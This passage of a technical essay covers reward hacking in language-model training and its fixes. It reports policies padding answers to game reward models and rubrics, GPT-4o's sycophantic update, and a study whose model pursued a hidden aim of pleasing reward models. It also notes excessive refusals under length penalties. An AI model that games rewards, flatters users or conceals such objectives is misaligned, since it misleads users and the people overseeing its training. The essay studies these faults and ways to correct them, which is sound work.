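Some PPO code has the same problem as GRPO. Liu and colleagues checked five open-source implementations of PPO, and all of them divided by response length, although the published formula does not. One was TRL, the library that Singhal and colleagues had used in 2023. If their version did the same, the training code may also have contributed to their models' longer answers. It can't be the whole explanation, because their reward models clearly gave higher scores to longer answers.

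Dividing by the standard deviation creates a different problem when the rewards come from a reward model. Suppose eight answers are equally good, but four contain a list and score 0.2 points higher. The standard deviation is 0.1, so the answers with lists get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. If lists scored two points higher, the advantages would be the same. When nothing else separates the answers, GRPO therefore trains on a slight format preference as strongly as on a large one. This is roughly like using a smaller β for such prompts.

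### Rubrics that mostly reward adding things

Some developers now replace the single score from a reward model with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for each prompt. Another language model, the verifier, checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is their share of the total weight. This makes the reward easier to inspect, but most criteria concern whether the answer contains particular content.

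Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, classified nearly 13,000 rubric criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria that reward the presence of a fact, disclaimer or style feature carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require the answer to be accurate or to leave something out carried 8.6%. A rubric writer can easily list ten relevant facts but can't list every way an answer might mislead or ramble.

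A rubric might have nine facts and one criterion against false statements, all weighted equally. An answer that adds three of the facts gains 30% of the available reward. If it also makes a false statement, it loses 10%, and further false statements don't reduce the reward any more. Like pay per stream, this rewards dividing an answer into as many countable items as possible. But a rubric rewards each item only once, so the incentive to add more ends when the answer has covered the list.

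The researchers trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on medical questions, using a strong verifier. The average length of its answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The share of presence criteria it met, by weight, rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its success on the other criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. For the same prompt at different stages of training, longer answers met more of the presence criteria (a correlation of 0.53), but length had no relationship with success on the other criteria.

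Three leading models from different companies then compared answers from before and after training. When given the rubric, they rated the trained policy's answer better on 85.8% of prompts, but when judging overall quality without it, they rated the untrained policy's answer better on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. A more accurate verifier can't fix this, because an answer can meet the rubric's criteria and still be worse.

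Mahmoud and colleagues describe the link between presence criteria and length as a correlation. They did not train a second policy on a balanced rubric, which would have tested whether the criteria caused the longer answers. They also used standard GRPO, which divides by length, so the answers could have lengthened because of the rubric, that division or both.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) provides evidence that the rubric reward does harm beyond making answers longer. A rubric-trained policy whose answers were 42% shorter scored no better for appropriateness. A model trained to imitate example answers from the same collection scored 66.3, compared with 54.1 for the untrained model. Training with the rubric as a reward left the score at 25.3, even after the researchers reweighted the criteria. The examples were therefore useful for imitation, and the harm came from maximising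 the sum of their criteria. A KL penalty with β = 0.04 restored appropriateness only by keeping the policy close to the untrained model, much as a stronger penalty had reduced the improvement of the 2023 policies.

### The sycophantic update of April 2025

OpenAI has published accounts of two cases in which a reward changed its models in ways it did not intend. The first was an update to GPT-4o, which was then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

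According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI also believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI did not publish the weights, but an invented example shows how a modest change in them could have had this effect. Suppose the main reward gives a flattering answer 0.2 points less than a frank one, and the user ratings give it 0.3 points more. If the main reward has 70% of the weight and the user ratings have 30%, the flattering answer scores 0.05 points lower overall. If the weights are equal, it scores 0.05 points higher. If the two answers start out equally likely, this change moves the optimal odds at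 β = 0.02 from 12 to 1 against the flattering answer to 12 to 1 in favour of it.

Automated evaluations of the update looked good, and users who tried it in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release. A trial that relies on users' approval is a poor check on a reward that also relies on their approval, since both can favour flattery.

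This account is OpenAI's early assessment, written a week after the release. It doesn't report any experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so it's uncertain how much the new reward contributed.

### How "goblin" spread through ChatGPT

The evidence is stronger for ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, its use of "goblin" rose by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this to the training for "Nerdy", an optional personality that users could select. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so these mentions were about 78 times as frequent per response with the personality as without it.

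OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward meant to encourage a playful, nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with those words. Nobody had intended to reward the words, but they were common in answers that the reward scored as playful.

The habit also spread to responses where this reward did not apply. During training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it. OpenAI suggests that later training reinforced the habit by reusing the model's own answers as examples to imitate. A search of the examples used for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

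OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more often, although it never had the Nerdy personality. In language model training, a habit can outlast its reward because old outputs are used to train the next model. A streaming service that changes its royalty rule doesn't have this problem with old songs.

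### Biases that training never rewarded

The goblins were one rewarded habit that spread to new situations. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues tested for a broader kind of spread in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They first taught a model about errors that reward models make, then trained it to exploit some of them. Afterwards, the model also did things that this training had never reinforced but that it had been taught reward models favour.

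The exponential formula, applied to each habit separately, can't explain this, since the unrewarded habits had no score to raise their probability. A more natural explanation is that the model learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models and used its information about them to pursue that aim. The researchers deliberately created the conditions for this, so the experiment shows that such generalisation can happen, but not how often it happens in ordinary training. It is most plausible for models trained on text about reward models' biases, which researchers describe at length in published papers.

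## Choosing a correction: which remedies carry over from music

Spotify dealt with 31-second rain recordings by changing what it paid for them. A developer whose model pads its answers can change the reward in much the same way, but the change affects the model through training rather than through people's decisions about what to upload. Some remedies from music work in both cases, while others depend on people responding to them.

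### Artists decide, training adjusts

An artist can read a new payment rule the day a service announces it, work out what it favours, and decide whether to write differently. A policy usually has no information about its reward, and a penalty for a fault has no effect until the policy produces that fault in an answer sampled during training. The model that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained was an exception, because its training text described reward models' errors.

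Record labels also select differently from a training algorithm. If a label drops a song, the songwriter's next one is unaffected unless the songwriter learns from the rejection. Training changes the policy that produces every later answer, so a bad reward can affect prompts it never covered, as happened with ChatGPT's goblins, and a correction can spread in the same way.

Artists compete for a fixed pool of money, but a reward model scores each answer separately, so no answer loses points when another gains them. GRPO introduces some similar competition because it compares each answer's score with its group's average. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a zero-sum structure.

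An example in *DRPO* (2025) shows how this can spoil a length penalty. Three of six answers to a question are correct and score 1, and the other three score 0. The penalty then lowers the correct answers' scores to 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2, depending on their length. The answer that scores 0.2 is now below the group's average of 0.255, so its advantage falls from +1 to −0.17, and training makes it less likely even though it is correct. An artist loses money for the same reason when their streams stay constant and everyone else's double.

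Artists who could earn more from a shorter song may still leave it long, because they like it that way or because concerts matter more to them than streams. The KL penalty restrains a language model more crudely, because it limits useful changes as well as padding, as it did in Singhal and colleagues' experiments.

Developers can also repeat the training with a single change, and do so much faster than a streaming service could test two royalty pools. Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model under more than a dozen versions of a length rule. Each run took 160 to 240 GPU-hours, or about a day on the machines they used.

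### Music as evidence

The best reason to study music is that people have spent years looking for gaps in its payment rules, with money at stake. Their behavior also resembles what happens in training. Uploaders cut rain recordings to the payment threshold but kept pop songs much longer, because pop songs had more to lose from being cut. A reward for length should likewise change a policy most on prompts where extra words don't lower the score. YouTube's ten-minute rule affected the subjects of videos as well as their length, so checking only the feature that a rule mentions can miss other changes.

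The case against using the analogy is, first, that nobody has established that pay per stream shortened ordinary songs. Even if it did, songs became shorter while the language model policies of 2023 became wordier, so the analogy can't predict whether a reward will shorten or lengthen answers. A developer can test directly whether a reward model favours long answers by using matched pairs of answers, and song lengths add nothing to the result.

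I find the second argument decisive for any question about the direction or size of an effect in a model. The evidence from music is more useful earlier, when a developer is choosing a rule and wants to know how people have got around similar ones.

### Penalties for length

The simplest correction is to penalize every token. Li and colleagues explain that this often fails because the policy can increase its reward by writing less, without doing the task.

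Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and every thousand tokens subtracts 0.2. On a hard problem, the policy is right 30% of the time if it writes 4,000 tokens and 5% of the time if it guesses in 500. The long attempt earns 0.30 − 0.80 = −0.50 on average, while the guess earns 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05, so training favours guessing. In Li and colleagues' runs, subtracting a length penalty quickly shortened responses and worsened performance at every strength they tried.

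Their alternative, GR³ (group relative reward rescaling), multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks with length:

$$\hat R_i=R_i\times\frac{1}{1+\alpha\,n_i/\bar n}$$

Here $\bar n$ is the average length of the answers in the group. A wrong answer gets a reward of 0 however short it is. With $\alpha=0.33$, and a group made up half of long attempts and half of guesses, the average reward in the example is 0.19 for a long attempt and 0.05 for a guess. The method requires rewards that are never negative, because multiplying a negative score by a small factor would raise it. For chat training, Li and colleagues therefore first convert the reward model's score to a number between 0 and 1.

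They tested GR³ on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of difficult user requests.

| Starting model | Training | Score | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 66.6 | 1,139 |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 |
| Qwen3-4B | GR³ | 85.9 | 1,377 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 77.2 | 1,171 |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 |
| Qwen3-8B | GR³ | 92.8 | 1,178 |

The policies trained with GR³ scored at least as well as those trained with GRPO and wrote about half as much. So most of the extra length under GRPO wasn't needed for the score. The reward model in these runs, Skywork-Llama-8B, doubled the length of answers to chat prompts, although it had penalised wordy solutions in the maths test.

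### Penalties for overlong answers

Some developers leave ordinary answers alone and penalise only those that pass a limit. The harshest version, which *DLER* (2025) describes as a truncation penalty, gives no reward to any answer over the limit. A fixed limit does most harm on problems that need long answers. When Li and colleagues trained a small reasoning model this way with a limit of 4,000 tokens, it scored 32.5 on the AIME 2024 competition problems, compared with 41.0 under GRPO. On the easier MATH500 problems, the scores were almost equal, at 86.5 and 87.2.

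*Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) goes further and scores an overlong answer at −1, below a wrong answer at 0. The penalty raises the chance of success needed to make a full attempt worthwhile. Suppose a quick guess is right 10% of the time, while a full attempt either succeeds, with probability $p$, or runs over the limit. The attempt scores $p-(1-p)=2p-1$ on average, so it does better than the guess only if $p$ is above 55%. If overlong answers scored 0, $p$ would only have to be above 10%.

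Gentler designs avoid the sudden drop. DAPO, a training method that Li and colleagues include in their comparison, starts the penalty a set distance before the limit and increases it steadily to one point. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) applies a penalty only to successful attempts. Turns under 2,000 tokens are not penalized, and the total penalty can't exceed 0.3, so a success worth one point still earns at least 0.7.

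Answers can also become too short. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) trains a model to write as human users do, and compares each response's length with that of the real one. It applies no penalty within a tolerated range, and penalizes responses more for being too short than for being too long. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), answers shrank almost to nothing under plain GRPO. The full method kept their length stable, but they grew out of control when its length penalty was removed. A developer therefore has to check whether answers are getting longer or shorter before choosing a penalty.

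### Rewarding brevity only in good answers

Weng and colleagues' method, QGLAS (quality-gated length advantage shaping), keeps length out of the decision about which answers to encourage. It first calculates each answer's advantage from quality alone, and then adds a bonus:

$$\tilde A_i=A_i+\lambda_g h_i$$

The number $h_i$ is above zero only if the answer already has a positive advantage and is shorter than the average answer with a positive advantage. It rises as the answer gets shorter, up to a maximum of 1. The strength $\lambda_g$ is larger when the good answers have similar quality scores and smaller when one is clearly better. In the *DRPO* example, all three correct answers would keep an advantage of at least +1, and the shortest would gain the most.

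The comparison on Qwen3-4B averages scores from three benchmarks and counts tokens in both the model's reasoning and its final answers. GRLC is an earlier method from NVIDIA.

| Training | Average score | Average tokens | Share of the quality gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5 | 3,792 | |
| Quality reward only | 32.0 | 4,207 | 100% |
| GR³ | 29.2 | 2,824 | 75.5% |
| GRLC | 29.1 | 2,877 | 74.9% |
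| QGLAS | 32.3 | 2,845 | 102.0% |

GR³ did worse here than in Li and colleagues' chat tests, where it didn't reduce performance. Those tests brought answers back to roughly their original length, whereas Weng and colleagues cut them to a quarter below it. A method may remove padding harmlessly but still do damage when it shortens answers further.

The average score also hides large differences between tasks. About nine-tenths of the net gain from training came from creative writing, which GPT-4.1 judged. On IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, the score fell from 29.2 to 26.9 with the quality reward alone and to 26.0 with QGLAS. The result is good evidence that QGLAS preserves what the model learns from the reward, but weaker evidence that the answers are better for users.

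The repeated runs help explain why the method works. The share of the gain that the policy kept fell from 102% to 75% when Weng and colleagues gave the bonus to poor answers as well, to 83% when they also penalised long good answers, and to 82% when they fixed the strength of the bonus. They also found that GR³ reversed the sign of 11.7% of advantages on average with graded rewards, compared with 0.3% when they reduced the same rewards to pass or fail. Cancelling those reversed signals during training raised the share of the gain that GR³ kept from 75.5% to 86.8%, so the reversals caused a good part of the loss.

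### Separate scores for length and quality

A reward model can instead learn to keep length apart from quality before the policy sees any score. The best-known early design is *ODIN* (2024), which gives the reward model two outputs, $r^Q$ for quality and $r^L$ for length. Their sum has to predict the judges' choices in the usual way. An extra term in the training loss pushes the two apart:

$$\big|\rho(r^Q,n)\big|-\rho(r^L,n)$$

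Here $\rho$ is the correlation with the number of tokens $n$. Minimizing this term drives the first correlation towards zero and the second towards one. The developer then discards $r^L$ and trains the policy on $r^Q$.

*ODIN* trained many policies with different settings and plotted each one's score against its average response length. At the same length, policies trained on $r^Q$ scored higher than those trained with a length penalty or clipped rewards, even though the other methods were tuned more. The models are now old, but the comparison is still unusually thorough.

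The design has two weaknesses. First, if thorough answers are longer, a quality score uncorrelated with length cannot fully reward thoroughness. Second, *ODIN* measures the correlation over batches that mix different prompts. If essays happened to score lower than one-line answers, the overall correlation could be zero even though $r^Q$ was still higher for the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

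A newer approach limits the information about length that the reward model can use. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* reports a correlation of 0.468 between score and length on RM-Bench, the lowest of the methods it tested. This correlation is still substantial, though some of it may reflect useful content.

### Length terms in direct preference optimisation

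Many developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves. DPO turns the formula for the best policy around. If $\pi$ is the best policy for some reward, then that reward must be

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\text{a constant for the prompt}$$

Subtracting one response's reward from another's cancels the constant. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability of each judgement in terms of the policy alone. Training then adjusts the policy to make the actual judgements as probable as possible.

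If judges favour long answers, the policy will learn to write them. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) first derived a length term to counter this. Starting from a reward with a penalty of $\alpha$ per token, the same algebra gives

$$P(y_w\text{ preferred to }y_l)=\sigma\big(u+\alpha(n_w-n_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $u$ is the difference between the two responses' rewards under the policy. When the longer answer wins, its length already accounts for part of the result, so the policy has less reason to change.

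*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) estimates the size of the bias during training instead of fixing it in advance. The number $\theta_k$ measures how much annotator $k$ favours a named feature, such as being at least 1.5 times as long as the other answer. A pair's weight in training depends on whether its winner had that feature. If $u=0$ and $\theta_k=1$, a vote for the long answer gets a weight of 0.27 and a vote for the short one 0.73. Ordinary DPO would give both 0.5.

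They first tested this on data where they had planted a bias: the answers ended in signatures, and the annotators favoured some kinds of name over others. Ordinary DPO raised the probability of the favoured kind from about one half to 0.96, and BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of that shift. With 227 real annotators, DPO made answers longer, and BA-DPO removed about half of that increase with no loss in judged quality.

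Ferrara and colleagues also prove a limit on any method of this kind. Adding $c$ to the reward for every long answer and subtracting $c$ from every annotator's bias leaves the probability of every vote unchanged. The votes can show that one annotator likes length more than another, but not whether all annotators overvalue length or long answers really are better. The developer has to decide that, either by keeping the starting model's share of long answers or by setting a target.

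Another correction averages the policy's reward over an answer's tokens. The reward is normally a sum over tokens, so it tends to be larger for long answers. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report for a small language model, uses the average with β = 5. This is the same as ordinary DPO with β = 0.05 when both answers have 100 tokens, and with β = 0.01 when both have 500, so the policy can move further from its starting point on long answers.

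In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), adding length normalisation to the method significantly lowered scores on two benchmarks, possibly because the change also reduced the effective β. An older variant in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) shortened answers by 10% to 40% and improved performance.

### Balancing the preference data

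If a reward model learned its preference from lopsided data, a developer can add pairs that favour the opposite. Bharadwaj and colleagues exaggerated one feature of existing answers, such as wordiness or jargon, and labelled the exaggerated versions as worse. After further training on these pairs, their reward models' choices differed from the majority human choice on 32.5% of test pairs, down from 39.4%. The average gap between how often models and people chose the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 percentage points to 10.0, while overall accuracy on RewardBench held steady.

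This takes little data. *RewardExplainer* starts with 500 pairs for each suspect preference. GPT-4o rewrites the worse answer to have the suspect feature, and a judge keeps the pair only if the other answer is still better and lacks the feature. This left between 528 and 811 pairs for each of three reward models. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, about 500 one-sided pairs were enough to create a preference for lists, so a few hundred could plausibly reduce one.

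Adding too many new pairs could overcorrect the preference for lists. If lists win 65.5% of the time, as they did in Bharadwaj and colleagues' training data, adding 310 pairs in which the list loses for every 1,000 existing pairs would lower that rate to 50%. But people mostly liked the lists too, so 50% is the wrong target. A developer first needs human votes on matched pairs, and should aim for the rate those votes support.

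### Changing a reward model's neurons

Shinoda and colleagues correct a reward model without retraining it. In their method, CIRM (causal intervention for reward models), they look for individual neurons that track five features: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold type and overlap in wording with the prompt. They run 500 examples through the reward model and measure how closely each neuron's activity correlates with each feature. They then replace the activity of the neurons with the strongest positive and negative correlations with its median value over those examples. These neurons now contribute the same to the scores of any two answers, so a difference in length can no longer affect the scores through those neurons.

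The number of neurons to fix is a setting that was chosen separately for each feature by testing 100 combinations. It came to 1.7% of all neurons for the reward model GRM and only 0.085% for FsfairX. Most of these neurons were in the early layers, which suggests that the models pick up these features before they process much of the meaning.

CIRM was compared with a penalty of one point per thousand characters and with a regression that estimates the effect of length and subtracts it. The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench, where the correct answer in each hard pair has the plainer style.

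| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | None | 86.7% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| GRM | Length penalty | 84.0% | 51.3% | 68.9% |
| GRM | Regression | 69.5% | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| GRM | CIRM | 86.2% | 47.6% | 68.6% |
| FsfairX | None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX | Length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| FsfairX | Regression | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX | CIRM | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

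The regression turned FsfairX's bias toward rich answers into a bias toward plain ones. CIRM avoids this largely by changing very little, and it left FsfairX about as biased as before. The simple penalty had the best overall accuracy for both models.

### Evaluation at equal length

Shinoda and colleagues also used the corrected reward models to label preference pairs, trained policies on them with DPO, and tested the policies on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one of its own. The raw win rate is how often GPT-4 Turbo picks the policy's answer. The length-controlled win rate is a regression estimate of how often it would do so if both answers were equally long. These are the results for policies that started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

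| Reward model | Correction | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | None | 37.5% | 47.5% | 2,193 |
| GRM | Length penalty | 44.5% | 40.2% | 1,571 |
| GRM | CIRM | 41.9% | 50.1% | 2,201 |
| FsfairX | None | 37.8% | 49.7% | 2,368 |
| FsfairX | Length penalty | 44.0% | 46.9% | 1,881 |
| FsfairX | CIRM | 39.5% | 51.2% | 2,345 |

Which method performs best depends on the measure. The length penalty is best when answers are compared at equal length, and CIRM is best on the raw count. The raw count includes any preference the judge has for long answers, while the length-controlled rate, like any comparison at equal length, leaves out the value of useful information that needs more words. Neither measure can replace human judgements of the answers at the length users would receive.

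CIRM hardly shortened the answers, so it is a poor choice for a developer who mainly wants to reduce length. Its gains with FsfairX may also be due to chance. The longer answer won in 63.2% of the labelled pairs before the correction and 63.4% after it, yet the raw win rate rose by 1.5 points. That rise is smaller than the standard error, which is about 1.8 points for a win rate near 50% on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. The results for GRM are more convincing, because the correction reduced the share of pairs won by the longer answer from 54.9% to 51.7%.

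Plotting score against length, as *ODIN* did, is more informative than either win rate. A developer can see how much quality each method loses as answers get shorter, and then choose a length. The drawback is that every point on the curve requires training a policy.

### Matching the remedies to music

Each of the main remedies in music has a rough counterpart in training.

| Remedy in music | Counterpart for models | Does it carry over? | New incentive | When to choose it |
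|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum duration | Penalty outside a length range | Yes, but usually as a maximum | To stop just inside the limit | The task has a known length range or a fixed budget |
| Pay per second | Average over tokens in DPO | Only in this altered form | To drift further on long answers | Preference pairs differ greatly in length |
| Cap on one listener's repeats | Clipped scores, or counting each rubric item once | Yes | To exploit features below the cap | A few answers get implausibly high scores |
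| Eligibility threshold | Brevity bonus only for good answers | Yes | To do just enough to qualify | Answers can be checked or ranked reliably |
| Fraud charge | Penalty for a detected exploit | Partly | To use versions the detector misses | The exploit is never useful and is easy to detect |

Output tends to cluster at a length limit. YouTube videos clustered just past ten minutes, and noise recordings should now cluster at two minutes. A gradual penalty like DAPO's weakens the incentive to end right at the limit, because exceeding it by one token lowers the reward by a small fraction of a point instead of eliminating it.

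Copying pay per second literally would backfire in language model training, because rewarding each token would encourage the padding that developers want to remove. A second of listening counts only because a listener chose to stay, whereas a policy produces its own tokens and nobody has to read them. The useful part of the idea is to choose a unit that the producer can't multiply at will, as averaging over tokens tries to do.

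Caps carry over better. Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero call a payment rule click-fraud-proof if a change in one user's streams can never change artists' pay by more than that user's subscription fee. User-centric payment and equal split meet this condition, but pro rata doesn't, which is why Deezer needs a separate cap. Clipping a reward model's scores similarly limits how much one inflated score can change the policy. *ODIN* found that a suitable limit improved results, but a very low one hindered learning because the policy got no extra reward for improving answers that already scored above it.

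Eligibility thresholds work better in training than they have in music. Spotify's minimum is a fixed number of streams, which a cheat can buy. In QGLAS, an answer must score above its own group's average for quality, so the threshold rises as the policy improves. This still depends on how good the quality score is. If confident nonsense scores well, short answers of that kind will earn the bonus.

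Spotify can deter a distributor with one large fine, but announcing a penalty doesn't change how a policy behaves, so fraud charges are much less effective in language model training. Suppose an exploit appears in one answer in a thousand and a detector catches half of the cases. With 512 answers in each training step, the penalty would apply about once every four steps, while every undetected case would keep its full reward. A developer therefore needs a detector that catches nearly every case.

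Balanced data, *ODIN* and CIRM have no close counterpart in music because they repair the measurement, which in music comes from listeners Spotify can't retrain. These methods are the natural first choice when a reward model disagrees with people about matched answers. If the reward model agrees with people but the answers are too expensive to produce, a brevity bonus for good answers is the better choice. In either case the developer has to examine the trained policy, because Lamparth and colleagues found that none of 30 published corrections had enough evidence to rule out that the bias had moved elsewhere.

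## Checking whether a correction removed a bias or moved it

Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model with length penalties of three different strengths. Under stronger penalties, the model gave shorter answers, but it also got more trivia questions wrong and sounded slightly more confident. A developer who checked only length would have counted the correction as a success.

### What the length penalty did

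The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps on prompts from UltraFeedback, with β = 0.02. The reward came from Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer reward models that penalised wordy maths solutions. They subtracted λ points from it for every hundred tokens, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and ran each setting with four random seeds.

They then tested all twelve policies on new questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and TriviaQA, where the model has to write the answer itself. For each TriviaQA question, the model also had to state the probability that the answer was right. To test for sycophancy, the researchers challenged the model's answers and counted how often it gave up a correct one.

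| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer gets more confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |
| Correct answers given up when challenged | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

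Training without a penalty did not change accuracy or confidence, so the penalty caused the damage. At λ = 8, the changes in length, TriviaQA accuracy and both confidence measures were statistically significant. At λ = 4, only the change in length was clearly significant. Sycophancy showed no consistent trend, and MMLU scores showed no sign of a problem.

Lamparth and colleagues think the penalty redirected training towards confidence. Reward models tend to give hedged answers lower scores. Fein and colleagues found that all five of the models they tested scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it was introduced with an admission of doubt. Hedging also uses tokens, so a policy can reduce its length penalty by dropping it. But the experiment did not test whether confidence earned the penalised policies more reward.

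The evidence that the model became less accurate is much stronger than the evidence that it became more confident. Stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 points at λ = 0 and by 43 points at λ = 8. Lower accuracy accounts for 15 points of that increase, and higher confidence for only 4. Perhaps the harsh penalty damaged the model, and its confidence did not fall along with its accuracy. At λ = 8 each extra token lowers the reward by 0.08 points, so by the exponential formula the best policy would favour an answer one token shorter by $e^{0.08/0.02}$, or about 55 to 1. Whether the penalty damaged the model or made it more confident, λ = 8 is a bad choice.

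The experiment covers one small model, one reward model and one set of prompts. Lamparth and colleagues also cite a study by Miao and colleagues that tried the same kind of penalty on three larger models and found a different fault, excessive refusals. That finding rests on examples rather than measurements, but it suggests that developers shouldn't assume the fault will always involve confidence.

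### What a correction can do

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing a policy trained on the old reward with one trained on the corrected reward. They ask whether true quality changed, and whether any spurious feature other than the target changed.

| True quality | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
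| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

They class the λ = 8 result as harmful bias substitution, using TriviaQA accuracy as a proxy for true quality. If the rise in confidence were only a by-product of the damage, "overcorrection" would be a better description. In a contaminated success, the answers improve on balance but also acquire a new fault, which a later round of training may strengthen.

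Overcorrection may happen because the correction is too strong or because the feature carried useful information. A developer can find out which by applying a quarter, a half and three quarters of the correction. If any of these gives better answers than the original reward did, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the feature probably carried useful information.

Bu and colleagues, whose results Lamparth and colleagues include in their survey, tested a reward model trained on data balanced for length. The resulting policy's answers averaged 125 tokens, down from 198 before reinforcement learning. GPT-4o preferred its answers in 25% of comparisons and the other policy's in 45%. This looks like overcorrection, but nobody measured the other features, so it could also be harmful substitution.

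### Why an audit set can't separate the outcomes

Suppose a reward model's score is the sum of an answer's length, confidence and quality, each measured in standard deviations from its average. People care only about quality. The correction removes length from the score, which leaves confidence plus quality. In the audit set, length, confidence and quality are unrelated.

Training, however, works on the starting model's answers, where they may be related. If they follow a normal distribution, the exponential formula shifts the average of each one by its covariance with the score, divided by β. Taking length out of the score therefore changes the average of a feature $\phi$ by

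$$\Delta_\phi=-\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\phi,\text{length})}{\beta}$$

The table applies this to four starting models with β = 1. The numbers follow Lamparth and colleagues' proof, except that longer answers here are less confident instead of more.

| Starting model | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
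| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| C | −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| D | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Length falls by one standard deviation in all four cases, as the developer intended. With model C, long answers contain more hedging, so removing the reward for length also raises confidence.

The audit set contains the same answers with the same scores in every case, so any statistic a developer calculates from it will be the same for all four models, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer. Adding more answers or features to the audit set doesn't help, because the outcome depends on what the starting model writes.

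If the audit answers come from the starting model, the developer can partly get round this by weighting each answer by $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$ to estimate what the trained policy would write. But with a small β, the highest-scoring answers get nearly all the weight, so the estimate may depend on only a few of them.

Despite the proof, an audit set can still help a developer discard poor reward models. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues with ten reward models of varying accuracy. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the quality of the results was 0.75 when the reward models were used to pick the best of several answers, and 0.61 after PPO training. Because the correlation is imperfect, a good score on an audit set isn't enough to approve a correction.

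### Two published corrections on five reward models

Lamparth and colleagues also tested two existing corrections for length. Huang and colleagues' calibration method fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it. Fein and colleagues' probe removes the verbosity direction inside the reward model. A small Llama model generated 64 answers to each AlpacaEval prompt, and each reward model selected the highest-scoring one before and after correction.

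The calibration reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 by the usual measure, which takes all prompts together. But a reward model is used to choose among answers to the same prompt, and among those answers it rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. The win rates below show how often the answer chosen with the corrected model beat the one chosen with the original, adjusted for length.

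| Reward model | Correlation within prompts: original | Calibrated | With probe | Win rate: calibrated | With probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
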